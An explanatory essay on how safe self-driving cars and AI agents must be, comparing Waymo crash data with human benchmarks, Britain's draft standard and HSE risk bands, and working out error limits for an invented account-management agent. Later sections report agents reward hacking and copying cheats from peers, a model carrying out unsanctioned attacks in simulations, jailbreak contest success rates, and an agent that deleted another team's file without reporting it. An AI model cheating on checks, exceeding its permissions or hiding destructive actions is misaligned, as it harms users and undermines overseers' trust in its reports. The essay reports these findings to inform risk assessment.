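Regulators can compare self-driving cars with human drivers, and a health service could compare an ambulance dispatch agent with human dispatchers in the same way. Under this comparative standard, a machine may operate if it causes no more harm than a human benchmark over the same exposure, which for cars is usually a million miles. Engineers call this a positive risk balance. The regulator doesn't have to put a monetary value on a death or work out what a human body can survive, but does have to choose which human to use as the benchmark.

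### Which human

The average driver is the easiest benchmark to measure, because governments already count crashes and miles. But the average includes drunk drivers, who are involved in about 30% of American road deaths. If drunk drivers cover 1% of all miles, sober drivers account for 70% of deaths over 99% of miles, so their death rate is 29% below the average. A car 10% safer than the average driver would meet the benchmark and still kill more people per mile than sober drivers do. Whether it saved lives would depend on how many of the miles it took over would otherwise have been driven drunk.

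Britain chose a stricter benchmark. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, self-driving cars must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and must make the roads safer overall. British law already uses a similar phrase to define careless driving. But nobody knows how often careful and competent drivers crash. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the same problem with the ideal driver it uses in simulations, who is unimpaired and always watching the hazard. It can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

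A regulator could also compare the machine with people driving cars that have the best technology already on sale. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than people driving recent models with modern driver assistance, which implies that the recent models had about 20% fewer than average. The choice of benchmark therefore matters most for machines that are only slightly better than the average driver. A machine with 10% fewer injury claims than average would fail the comparison with recent models, while Waymo passes both comparisons easily.

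### Britain's draft standard

Ministers will judge self-driving cars against a Statement of Safety Principles, which the government published in draft on June 17, 2026. The Department for Transport's consultation document, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes a standard equivalent to that of careful and competent drivers, rather than a higher one. It argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that adopting one would put Britain out of line with a planned UN regulation and delay the safety benefits.

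Most of the draft's ten principles describe good driving, such as obeying traffic law, keeping control and anticipating hazards. The sixth includes avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Under the tenth, comparisons of a self-driving car with British drivers should use drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding.

The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions, and left it out. British trials will be too small for some years to show whether a car meets one, and crash figures are available only after the car is on the road. Officials assume that cars which behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. That assumption is reasonable for faults an examiner can see, but a car could pass every test and still have a fault that appears once in a million miles. The Act requires an annual report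 on how safe the cars have been in use, which could reveal such a fault, but the public would already have been exposed to it.

The Department for Transport's summary of responses, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), lists 80 replies to an earlier call for evidence in 2025, 15 of them from individuals. The organisations included 11 safety and road user groups, nine insurers, seven developers or manufacturers and seven trade bodies. No disability group or university responded, although the draft lists disabled people among those most at risk in a collision. The department also commissioned six public workshops in three places. Participants moderately supported the "careful and competent" standard, and supported it more once they understood that it meant better than average.

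The consultation on the draft statement was to close on September 9, 2026, according to the law firm CMS's briefing *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The statement was still a draft in late 2026, and the minister expects the full regulatory framework by late 2027, according to the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026).

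### What the crash records show

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. They had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, or about three instead of 58.

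The comparison group is everyone driving a passenger vehicle in the same counties, drunk or sober, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the injury crash figure for human drivers, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

Location makes a larger difference. Waymo has slightly more injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco than in Phoenix (0.67 against 0.56). But compared with human drivers, it has 90% fewer in San Francisco and only 71% fewer in Phoenix, because human drivers crash over three times as often in San Francisco. A company could therefore report a larger reduction by moving its cars to a city where people crash more.

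*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, supports the general result. It counted only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo had 4% more than human drivers. The researchers couldn't calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage.

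Waymo's figures also show which injury crashes its cars avoid:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of the injury crashes that driverless cars still have, and usually the other vehicle hits the driverless car. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The review relied largely on Waymo's own descriptions, but Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) found a similar pattern in federal data on several companies. In the more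 severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them, while human drivers hit others as often as they were hit.

Most of the mistakes Waymo's cars made involved stopping in the wrong place. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car that wasn't cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a traffic lane. About two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck reported back pain.

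Empty cars complicate the comparison because they have no passengers to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car, and that this explains about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82%, which is a good reason to think the cars do crash less.

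The empty miles still matter when measuring the risk of each journey. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a Waymo drives 1.9 miles for each mile it carries someone, so an 82% reduction per mile driven becomes about 66% per mile with a rider. Human taxis also drive empty, so the fair comparison depends on how the rider would otherwise have travelled.

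### Deaths

Waymo doesn't compare deaths separately because its cars haven't driven far enough. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so at the human rate Waymo would have had about 2.7 fatal crashes by June 2026. Even at that rate, there would be a 7% chance of having none. Koopman estimates in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that a car would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it beats the human rate. A single fatal crash raises that to about 470 million.

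Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes. Understanding AI describes one from September 2025, in which a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind as it pulled into a parking lot, and the impact threw the rider in front of another car. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man died in Dallas after a car struck him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. Neither account shows that the Waymo was to blame. But human fatality rates also include crashes in which the driver did nothing wrong, so an analyst who excluded crashes where the Waymo was blameless would have to exclude the same kind of crash from the human rate.

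The large fall in serious injuries makes a rise in deaths unlikely on the streets Waymo studied. It is weaker evidence about freeways, which the comparison excludes, and about future software, because the 271 million miles combine many versions of the system.

### Releasing a slightly better car

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation asked whether regulators should wait until self-driving cars are nearly perfect before allowing them. They simulated 500 possible futures and, in each, compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives in nearly all of the futures, often hundreds of thousands more in the long run.

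Whether releasing self-driving cars early saves lives can depend on whether it speeds up or delays the arrival of safer ones. Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year and self-driving cars would do a tenth of the driving. Cars 10% safer than human drivers would save 400 lives a year, and cars 75% safer would save 3,000. If the better cars will arrive in five years anyway, releasing the 10% safer cars now would save 2,000 lives in the meantime. If experience on the road brings the better cars forward by a year, early release would save another 2,600. But if early crashes cause a backlash that keeps the better cars off the road for more than eight months, early release would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

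The evidence on backlash is mixed. In 2023 a vehicle knocked a woman into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car stopped on top of her, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following year, but Waymo kept expanding.

A 10% threshold is also almost impossible to check in advance. At the human death rate, it would take more than 20 billion miles of driving to distinguish a car that is 10% safer from one that is no safer. That is over 70 times as far as Waymo has driven. A regulator would have to allow the car onto the roads in large numbers before finding out whether it met the threshold.

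### When the average is not enough

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, accepts that these cars don't have to be perfect. Koopman also accepts that regulators shouldn't hold them back once they are as safe as human drivers on average, provided they meet other conditions too. But Koopman imagines a case in which self-driving cars replace every human driver in the United States and deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. Koopman argues that the public would rightly reject this even though it saves 30,000 lives a year.

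Koopman's proposal would require a car to meet several conditions, and a good result on one couldn't make up for failing another. The car would have to match comparable human-driven vehicles on average, avoid crashes as well as a competent professional, obey traffic rules unless it had a good reason not to, and not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group. The British draft takes a similar approach, combining a human benchmark with rules on lawful driving and on particular groups.

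One objection is that enforcing every condition can lead to more deaths. In Koopman's example, banning the cars for a year while engineers fixed the fault would mean 30,000 more deaths. A regulator could avoid most of those deaths by banning the cars only near schools until the fault was fixed. The conflict between enforcing the conditions and saving lives is hardest to resolve when nobody can separate the dangerous behaviour from the rest of the system. Whoever sets the conditions must also decide how finely to divide people into groups, because with enough groups, one will look worse off by chance.

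Waymo's figures show no sign that injuries have shifted to pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. But injury figures leave out other behaviour that Koopman considers unsafe, such as blocking fire trucks or driving past stopped school buses. Averages can also hide the risk of many cars failing at once. In April 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped all over Wuhan, some on freeways, apparently causing several crashes.

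### What people say and what they ride

Surveys suggest that people want much more than a 10% improvement. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Peng Liu and colleagues (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk, with one group judging self-driving cars and the other human-driven ones. The researchers compared the risk levels that equal shares of each group accepted, and found that self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. Half of the respondents wanted a risk about a hundredth of today's.

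Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) looked for the reasons in three studies with 4,566 participants. They found that people distrust algorithms and also think they drive better than average, so a car that merely beats the average driver seems worse to them than driving themselves. Their belief about their own driving is partly correct, although the researchers treat it as a bias. If drunk drivers raise the average risk as much as in the earlier example, most sober drivers are safer than average.

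Waymo's injury-crash record is about 5.6 times as safe as the human benchmark, which would meet Liu's tolerable level but not the stricter one. Hubbard reports 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. Those passengers chose to ride, and may have cared more about price or convenience than crash rates. Ride counts don't measure what risk other people on the street would accept, or what people who avoid the cars think. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners feel uncomfortable about the cars, although they tend to expect them to become as safe as human-driven cars one day.

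### Comparing an office agent with people

A company with a customer-support agent could adopt the same standard and require the agent to close cases at least as accurately as its account managers. Usually it would first have to measure the managers' accuracy, since few offices do. A manager's mistake may be noticed only if a merchant complains, while software can log everything the agent does. Robotaxi companies similarly report scrapes that human drivers never mention, so IIHS had to remove minor incidents before comparing robotaxis with human drivers.

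The company could have reviewers check a random mix of closed cases without telling them whether the agent or a person closed each one. It should compare cases of similar difficulty, because an agent that passes every hard case to a person will have a low error rate even if its judgement is poor. It also has to choose which human to compare the agent with, since an average account manager on a busy Friday is a weaker benchmark than a careful one with time to read the whole record. Even if the agent does better than the average manager, that is a poor reason to leave out a cheap safeguard that would halve its mistakes.

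Even a fair comparison of error rates leaves out how much the machine is used. Koopman warns that cheap self-driving cars could increase total driving so much that deaths rise even if each mile is somewhat safer. Similarly, an agent that makes half as many mistakes per case but handles three times as many cases will make 50% more mistakes in total.

Some tasks have no human worker to compare the agent with. Suppose the company has an agent search ten years of merchant records every night and merge the duplicates, which nobody did before because it would have taken thousands of hours. Without the agent, the records would contain some duplicates but no wrong merges, so each wrong merge is a new harm. Testing people on a sample would show how accurately they could do the work, but not whether the work is worth the mistakes. The company would have to weigh the value of tidier records against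 the damage from wrong merges, and could reduce that damage by keeping the original records so that staff can undo a merge.

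## Working out a threshold for one AI agent

A deployer can set an agent's risk limit by matching the human error rate, putting a price on the harm, or capping the risk to each person. These methods can give very different limits for the same agent. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, combines a cap with cost-benefit reasoning. Its numbers concern deaths, but a deployer can use the same structure for other harms.

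### Three bands of risk

The scheme began with a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station planned for the Suffolk coast. The inspector, Frank Layfield, reported in 1986 that the public had too little information to understand how officials regulated nuclear safety, and recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), and revised the document in 1992 after a second inquiry, into a reactor at Hinkley Point, had examined it.

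HSE distinguished between accepting a risk and tolerating it. People who accept a risk are prepared to take it more or less as it is, whereas people who tolerate one put up with it for a benefit and expect whoever controls it to keep reducing it where they can.

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) applies the idea to industry in general and sorts risks into three bands. HSE treats a risk in the top band as unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow it. A risk in the middle band is tolerable if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A risk in the bottom band is broadly acceptable, and HSE doesn't usually ask for more precautions.

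For members of the public, the middle band runs from a one in a million to a one in 10,000 risk of death a year, the same as for nuclear power. Workers have the same lower limit, but their upper limit is one in 1,000. Under a separate HSE limit for disasters, an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site should have no more than a one in 5,000 chance of happening each year.

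Between the limits, operators compare the cost of each precaution with the harm it would prevent, and can refuse it only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE has suggested that the cost of a precaution protecting the public may have to be between two and ten times its benefit to count as grossly disproportionate, with the higher figure for larger risks.

HSE derived its upper limits from the activities that are hardest to control, so they "rarely bite", as HSE puts it. In 1999–2000, for example, the risk of death for British construction workers was one in 21,438, about a twentieth of the limit. Most reductions in risk therefore come from the duty to keep reducing it.

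A low average doesn't always make a risk acceptable either. In the late 1990s gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in Britain, which is inside the broadly acceptable band. HSE still took firm action against landlords who skipped safety checks, because their tenants faced a greater risk. HSE describes its figures as guidelines to be applied with common sense, though some safety consultants think industry has shown too little of it. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues note how widely companies rely on the 2001 document in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

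### Three limits for the same agent

This example uses an invented company and invented figures. The company has 250,000 customers, and its AI agent makes a million changes a year to their accounts, or four per customer. Each change saves the company $2 in staff time. Sometimes the agent deletes an account it should have kept, which costs the customer $5,000 in lost records and business. For simplicity, the example assumes that the agent makes no other harmful mistakes.

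Before the company had the agent, its staff wrongly deleted an account once in every 1,000 changes. If the company only requires the agent to match that rate, it allows 1,000 wrong deletions a year.

Under a cost-benefit test, the $2 saved on each change has to cover the expected loss. The break-even error rate is $2 ÷ $5,000, or one in 2,500, which allows 400 wrong deletions.

Alternatively, the company could decide that no customer should face more than a one-in-10,000 chance each year of losing an account. With four changes per customer a year, the agent could then make at most one wrong deletion in 40,000 changes, or 25 a year.

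| Rule | Highest error rate | Wrong deletions a year | Customers' losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match past staff | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | $5 million |
| Break even | 1 in 2,500 | 400 | $2 million |
| Cap each customer's risk | 1 in 40,000 | 25 | $125,000 |

The break-even figure depends on what would happen without the agent. One in 2,500 is correct if nobody would otherwise make the changes. But if staff would make them and cause $5 million of losses, the agent could cause up to $7 million before its $2 million saving was used up. That is 1,400 wrong deletions, or one in 714. A cost-benefit test that starts from the staff's record therefore allows the agent to lose up to 400 more accounts than the staff would, in exchange for the saving.

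The cap needs its own justification. One in 10,000 is also HSE's limit for a member of the public, but that limit is for the risk of death, which is much more serious than losing an account. The company could argue that a customer who stays for 20 years would have a one-in-500 chance of ever losing an account and that few customers would object to that, but it would be better to ask them.

The cap also holds only for the average customer. Someone whose account changes 40 times a year would face a risk of one in 1,000, ten times the cap. HSE's upper limit applies to every individual, so a company that followed it strictly would have to reduce the agent's error rate to one in 400,000 or treat its busiest accounts differently, for example by blocking the agent from deleting them.

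The staff also never came close to meeting the cap. Suppose the agent makes one wrong deletion in 5,000 changes. That is eight times the permitted rate, but if the company keeps the agent switched off until it improves, staff will wrongly delete 1,000 accounts a year instead of the agent's 200. The cap should therefore apply to the staff's process too. Since both exceed it, the company can reasonably use the agent in the meantime, provided it has a plan and a date for getting below the cap, so that the temporary exception doesn't become the real threshold.

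Under HSE's scheme, a company that meets the cap still has to consider further precautions. Suppose that for $200,000 a year it could keep deleted accounts for 90 days, so that a wrong deletion would cost the customer only $20 in wasted time. With 25 wrong deletions a year, this would prevent $124,500 of losses. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the precaution, but the company has to go ahead if it must spend up to twice the benefit, as HSE's lowest multiple for protecting the public would require.

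### When the company can restore deleted accounts

Once customers can get their accounts back, the break-even error rate rises from one in 2,500 to $2 ÷ $20, or one in ten. The cost-benefit test would then allow 100,000 wrong deletions a year, and a typical customer would have a 34% chance of at least one. No company could run a service like that. The test allows it because the $20 covers only the time a customer spends on one restored account, not the loss of customers who would stop trusting the company and leave.

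The calculation also assumes that every restoration works. If one in 100 fails, the average loss from a wrong deletion is about $70, most of it from the failed restorations, and the break-even rate falls to about one in 35. At that rate, about 287 customers a year would still lose their accounts for good, more than 11 times the cap.

If the company applies its cap only to permanent losses, it can allow 2,500 wrong deletions a year, or one in 400, because only 25 of them will be permanent. This is looser than the staff's old rate of one in 1,000. The company should probably keep the staff's rate as its limit, since customers have no reason to accept more wrong deletions than before. Permanent losses would then be about ten a year, well under the cap.

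### How many clean trials it takes

A company that sets a limit of one in 40,000 has to find out whether its agent meets it. If the agent's true error rate is p, its chance of making n independent changes without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that remains plausible after a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean changes, the company can be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below the staff's old rate of one in 1,000. The same confidence that the rate is below the break-even limit takes 7,500 clean changes, and for the cap it takes about 120,000. Koopman's figure of 300 million miles for self-driving cars comes from the same rule.

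At a million changes a year, the agent would take about 44 days to make 120,000. The company can run the trial without harming anyone by having the agent propose deletions and holding each one until a person has reviewed it. Reviewers looking for wrong deletions can skip all other changes, so if one change in 20 is a deletion, they have 6,000 to check.

Human reviewers will miss some of the errors. If they miss half, the company needs twice as many changes with no detected errors to support the same conclusion. Automated reviewers also miss errors. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in its evaluations, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases.

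A trial that allows no mistakes also fails many good agents. An agent that makes one mistake in 80,000 changes is twice as safe as the cap requires, but it has a 78% chance of making at least one mistake in 120,000 changes. The company could allow one mistake and extend the trial to about 190,000 changes, as long as it decides this before starting. The company also can't keep repeating the trial until the agent passes, because an agent exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing any single trial but a 40% chance of passing at least one in ten.

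The company needs far fewer trials if it can restore what the agent deletes. To show that permanent losses are below one in 40,000, it can show separately that wrong deletions are below one in 400, which takes 1,200 changes without a wrong deletion, and that failed restorations are below one in 100, which takes 300 restorations without a failure. That is 1,500 trials instead of 120,000. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the failures are independent, which they aren't if the agent sometimes deletes an account together with its backup.

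### Why a clean record can mislead

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the company runs 1,200 different requests 100 times each to get its 120,000 trials. If the agent nearly always handles the same request in the same way, the trials amount to only about 1,200 independent tests, and the upper bound is closer to one in 400 than one in 40,000. A 44-day trial in spring would also miss a fault that appears only when the company closes dormant accounts at the end of the year, when the agent could delete thousands of accounts in one night despite a perfect record until then.

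Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could reward hack, meaning cheat on a task to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents cheated after seeing it. Testing one copy of an agent is therefore not a test of the system a company runs when it deploys hundreds of copies with a shared record of their work.

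Replacing the model also weakens the old evidence. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models when asked only to complete a cybersecurity test. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so the result doesn't show how often the released product would do this. But it shows that a newer model can behave worse in some respects. If the company needs 44 days to test each version and its supplier replaces the model every two months, the agent will be on trial most of the time. The company could ask the supplier to keep an old version available, or rely on recovery so that each trial can be short.

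Random testing is least informative about attackers, who look for the rare input that makes the agent fail. In November 2026 the security startup Gray Swan held a public contest in which 4,508 people tried to defeat the safeguards of 26 AI models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 2.8% of their 5.7 million attempts succeeded. Even the hardest model to break failed in 0.3% of attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 against that model would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

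Skill matters as well as persistence. Only 1,179 of the contestants broke anything, so the average is a poor guide to what a good attacker can do. A limit on errors in ordinary work therefore can't cover attacks, and the company needs separate controls for them, such as a cap on how many accounts the agent can delete in an hour.

### What tests of current agents show

Published tests give a rough idea of whether one error in 40,000 is realistic. Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, includes the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the worst of the 20 models.

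Gray Swan counts tampering with the scoring, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one of its scenarios, which is close to the invented company's problem, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

Even the best score, 0.8%, is 320 times the invented company's cap and eight times its staff's old error rate. But the score and the cap don't measure the same thing, because Gray Swan picks situations in which an agent has a chance to cheat, and most account changes don't offer one. If one change in 1,000 did, and each instance of cheating led to a wrong deletion, an agent that cheats 0.8% of the time would wrongly delete eight accounts a year, within the cap of 25, while one that cheats 4.1% of the time would delete 41.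 The company can't tell whether an agent would stay within the cap without knowing how often its own work gives the agent a chance to cheat, and ordinary mistakes would add to the wrong deletions.

The test is also too small to confirm a strict limit. Faisal says Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. If every scenario had ten variants, there would be 1,250 runs, and a model that never cheated in any of them could still have an error rate of one in 417. The actual scores also have wide uncertainty ranges. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%. These results are good enough to rule out an agent that cheats in half its runs and to choose between models whose scores are far apart.

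A good score on cheating also doesn't guarantee a good score on something else. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven best scores on cheating, but Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. A company whose agent reads customers' emails might care more about prompt injection.

User reports are a good source of failures to include in a trial. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, 622 of which involve destructive actions. An AI classifier rated 79% of all the incidents as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The complaints can't supply an error rate, because nobody has verified them or knows how many tasks went well.

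### Singapore's advice to deployers

Singapore has published some of the most detailed official guidance for companies that deploy agents. Its digital ministry, MDDI, announced the first version in January in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Its media and technology regulator, IMDA, published the revised edition, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), in May, after more than 60 companies had commented.

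IMDA tells companies to weigh the risk of each use against its benefits. It lists factors that affect how severe and how likely a failure would be, but attaches no numbers to them. Severity depends on how much error the task can tolerate, what data and systems the agent can reach, whether it can change records, and whether anyone can reverse the changes. Likelihood rises with the agent's freedom to plan its own work, the complexity of the task, and exposure to outside systems. IMDA also notes that ordinary software with fixed rules suits some tasks better than an agent does.

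In one of its case studies, Dayos, a business software company, set an AI agent's permissions by scoring each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer's involvement, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't handle the last 10%, which include security changes.

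This is a sensible way to sort tasks, and it would put the invented company's permanent deletions in the last group. But it includes little about error rates. Dayos describes the fully automated requests, which include requests for access to systems, as reversible. Staff can withdraw access granted by mistake, but by then someone may have read a confidential file. The audits would be more useful if Dayos had stated how many errors in a sample would move a type of request out of the automated group.

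GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, uses scores instead. Its *For AI Developers* tells teams to list what their agent can do, identify the risks, choose controls, and assess the risk that remains. In its example, a team building a fact-checking agent multiplies impact by likelihood for each risk and keeps only the risks that score above nine. Attacks through malicious websites score 20 (4 × 5), so they stay on the list. File deletion scores 1 (1 × 1) because the agent can only read files, so the team drops it.

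Multiplying the scores can hide rare, severe failures. If five is the highest score for impact, a disaster with the lowest likelihood score gets only 5 × 1 = 5 and drops off the list before anyone considers controls. Permanent account deletions at one in 40,000 might well score that low. A team could avoid this by keeping every risk with the highest impact score.

GovTech offers no standard template for the last step because what is acceptable depends heavily on the use. Each team decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That is reasonable for a guide that covers everything from fact-checking to payments, but a team under pressure to launch has a reason to find its own remaining risk acceptable. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that thresholds should be quantitative even when the estimates are uncertain,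 so that people can tell when they are getting close to one. The paper is about cyberattacks, but its argument is stronger for account deletions, because a company can count them.

### When to revise the threshold

HSE reviews its decisions after a suitable interval, because new knowledge, better technology or a change in public concern can make an old standard inadequate. GovTech also recommends periodic review, and IMDA tells companies to reassess the risks when monitoring detects an anomaly. A company can make IMDA's instruction more precise by deciding in advance what counts as an anomaly.

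An agent at the cap of 25 wrong deletions a year averages about two a month. It will make six or more in only about one month in 50, so six in a month is a good reason to pause the agent and investigate. An agent as error-prone as the old staff would reach six in just over two days. To catch shared faults, the company could also stop the agent automatically after two wrong deletions in the same hour, which would happen by chance about once in 28 years for an agent at the cap. Both alarms work only if the company learns about mistakes quickly, so it would have to notify customers whenever the agent deletes an account.

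The company sometimes has to recalculate the threshold even if nothing has gone wrong. If customers start making eight changes a year instead of four, the agent's permitted error rate has to halve to keep each customer's risk the same. If the number of customers doubles instead, each one's risk stays the same but twice as many are harmed, and the company has to decide whether to limit the total as well. If the company cuts the time it keeps deleted accounts from 90 days to seven, more losses will become permanent, and the limit of one in 400 will no longer be valid.

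A new model, a new tool or wider permissions should also lead to a review, because they can change how serious mistakes are as well as how often they happen. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that more capable models could do more harm when they cheat, even if they cheat no more often. For example, an agent that learns to get around the hourly deletion limit is more dangerous even if its error rate stays the same.

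The company should need less evidence to tighten the threshold than to loosen it. It can tighten the threshold on suspicion alone, since doing so mostly requires some extra staff time. Before loosening it, the company should have evidence that the harm has become smaller or easier to reverse. The agent's failure to meet the old threshold isn't evidence of either.

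## How cautious the agent itself should be

A risk threshold limits how much harm an agent may cause, but within that limit the agent still chooses between safer and riskier options. An agent booking a trip can pick a cheap flight with a tight connection or a more expensive one with two hours to spare. Its choice depends partly on its risk attitude, meaning how much weight it gives to bad outcomes.

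Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of two diners, Nate and Kate, who are choosing between a fashionable restaurant that takes no reservations and a mediocre one that does. Both value dinner at the fashionable restaurant more than twice as much, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table there. Nate goes to the fashionable restaurant, while Kate books the mediocre one. Suppose the mediocre dinner is worth 10 points to each of them, the fashionable one 24, and going without dinner zero. Nate's plan is then worth 12 points on average. A risk-neutral person considers only the average and chooses as Nate does. Kate is risk-averse, because she gives up two points on average to be sure of eating. An AI assistant booking for them would need to know their attitudes to risk as well as their tastes and the odds.

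People are often cautious about money because extra money matters less to them the more they have. Someone may prefer £100 for certain to a 50% chance of £300 because the first £100 would make more difference to them than the next £200. This doesn't explain caution about saving lives if the third life matters as much as the first. Developers usually build agents to get the highest expected score on a set of goals, which makes the agents risk-neutral about that score even if nobody meant to choose a risk attitude.

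### Who the agent stands in for

An agent acts on someone's behalf, but it is often unclear whose. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem. A self-driving car could stand in for its owner, who would otherwise be driving, or for the designer or regulator who decides how thousands of such cars behave.

Owners of self-driving cars have their own reasons to accept a common rule about driving style, because traffic would be worse for all of them if everyone chose a selfish one. A common rule about risk is harder to agree on. A cautious owner's odds don't improve when other people's cars take more risks, so that owner has no reason to accept a risk-neutral rule.

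Thoma imagines an AI system that runs a rescue centre and can send its team to one of two accidents. At one, the team will certainly save one person. At the other, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The gamble saves 1.5 people on average, so a risk-neutral system always takes it. Many human coordinators would save the one person, and Thoma considers that neither irrational nor immoral. If the system stands in for a coordinator, it should be able to make the same choice.

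A designer's instruction, however, applies to every such emergency. If the emergencies are independent of one another, the results look like this:

| Emergencies | Saved by the certain option | Average saved by gambling | Chance that gambling saves fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 17% |
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | Under one in a trillion trillion |

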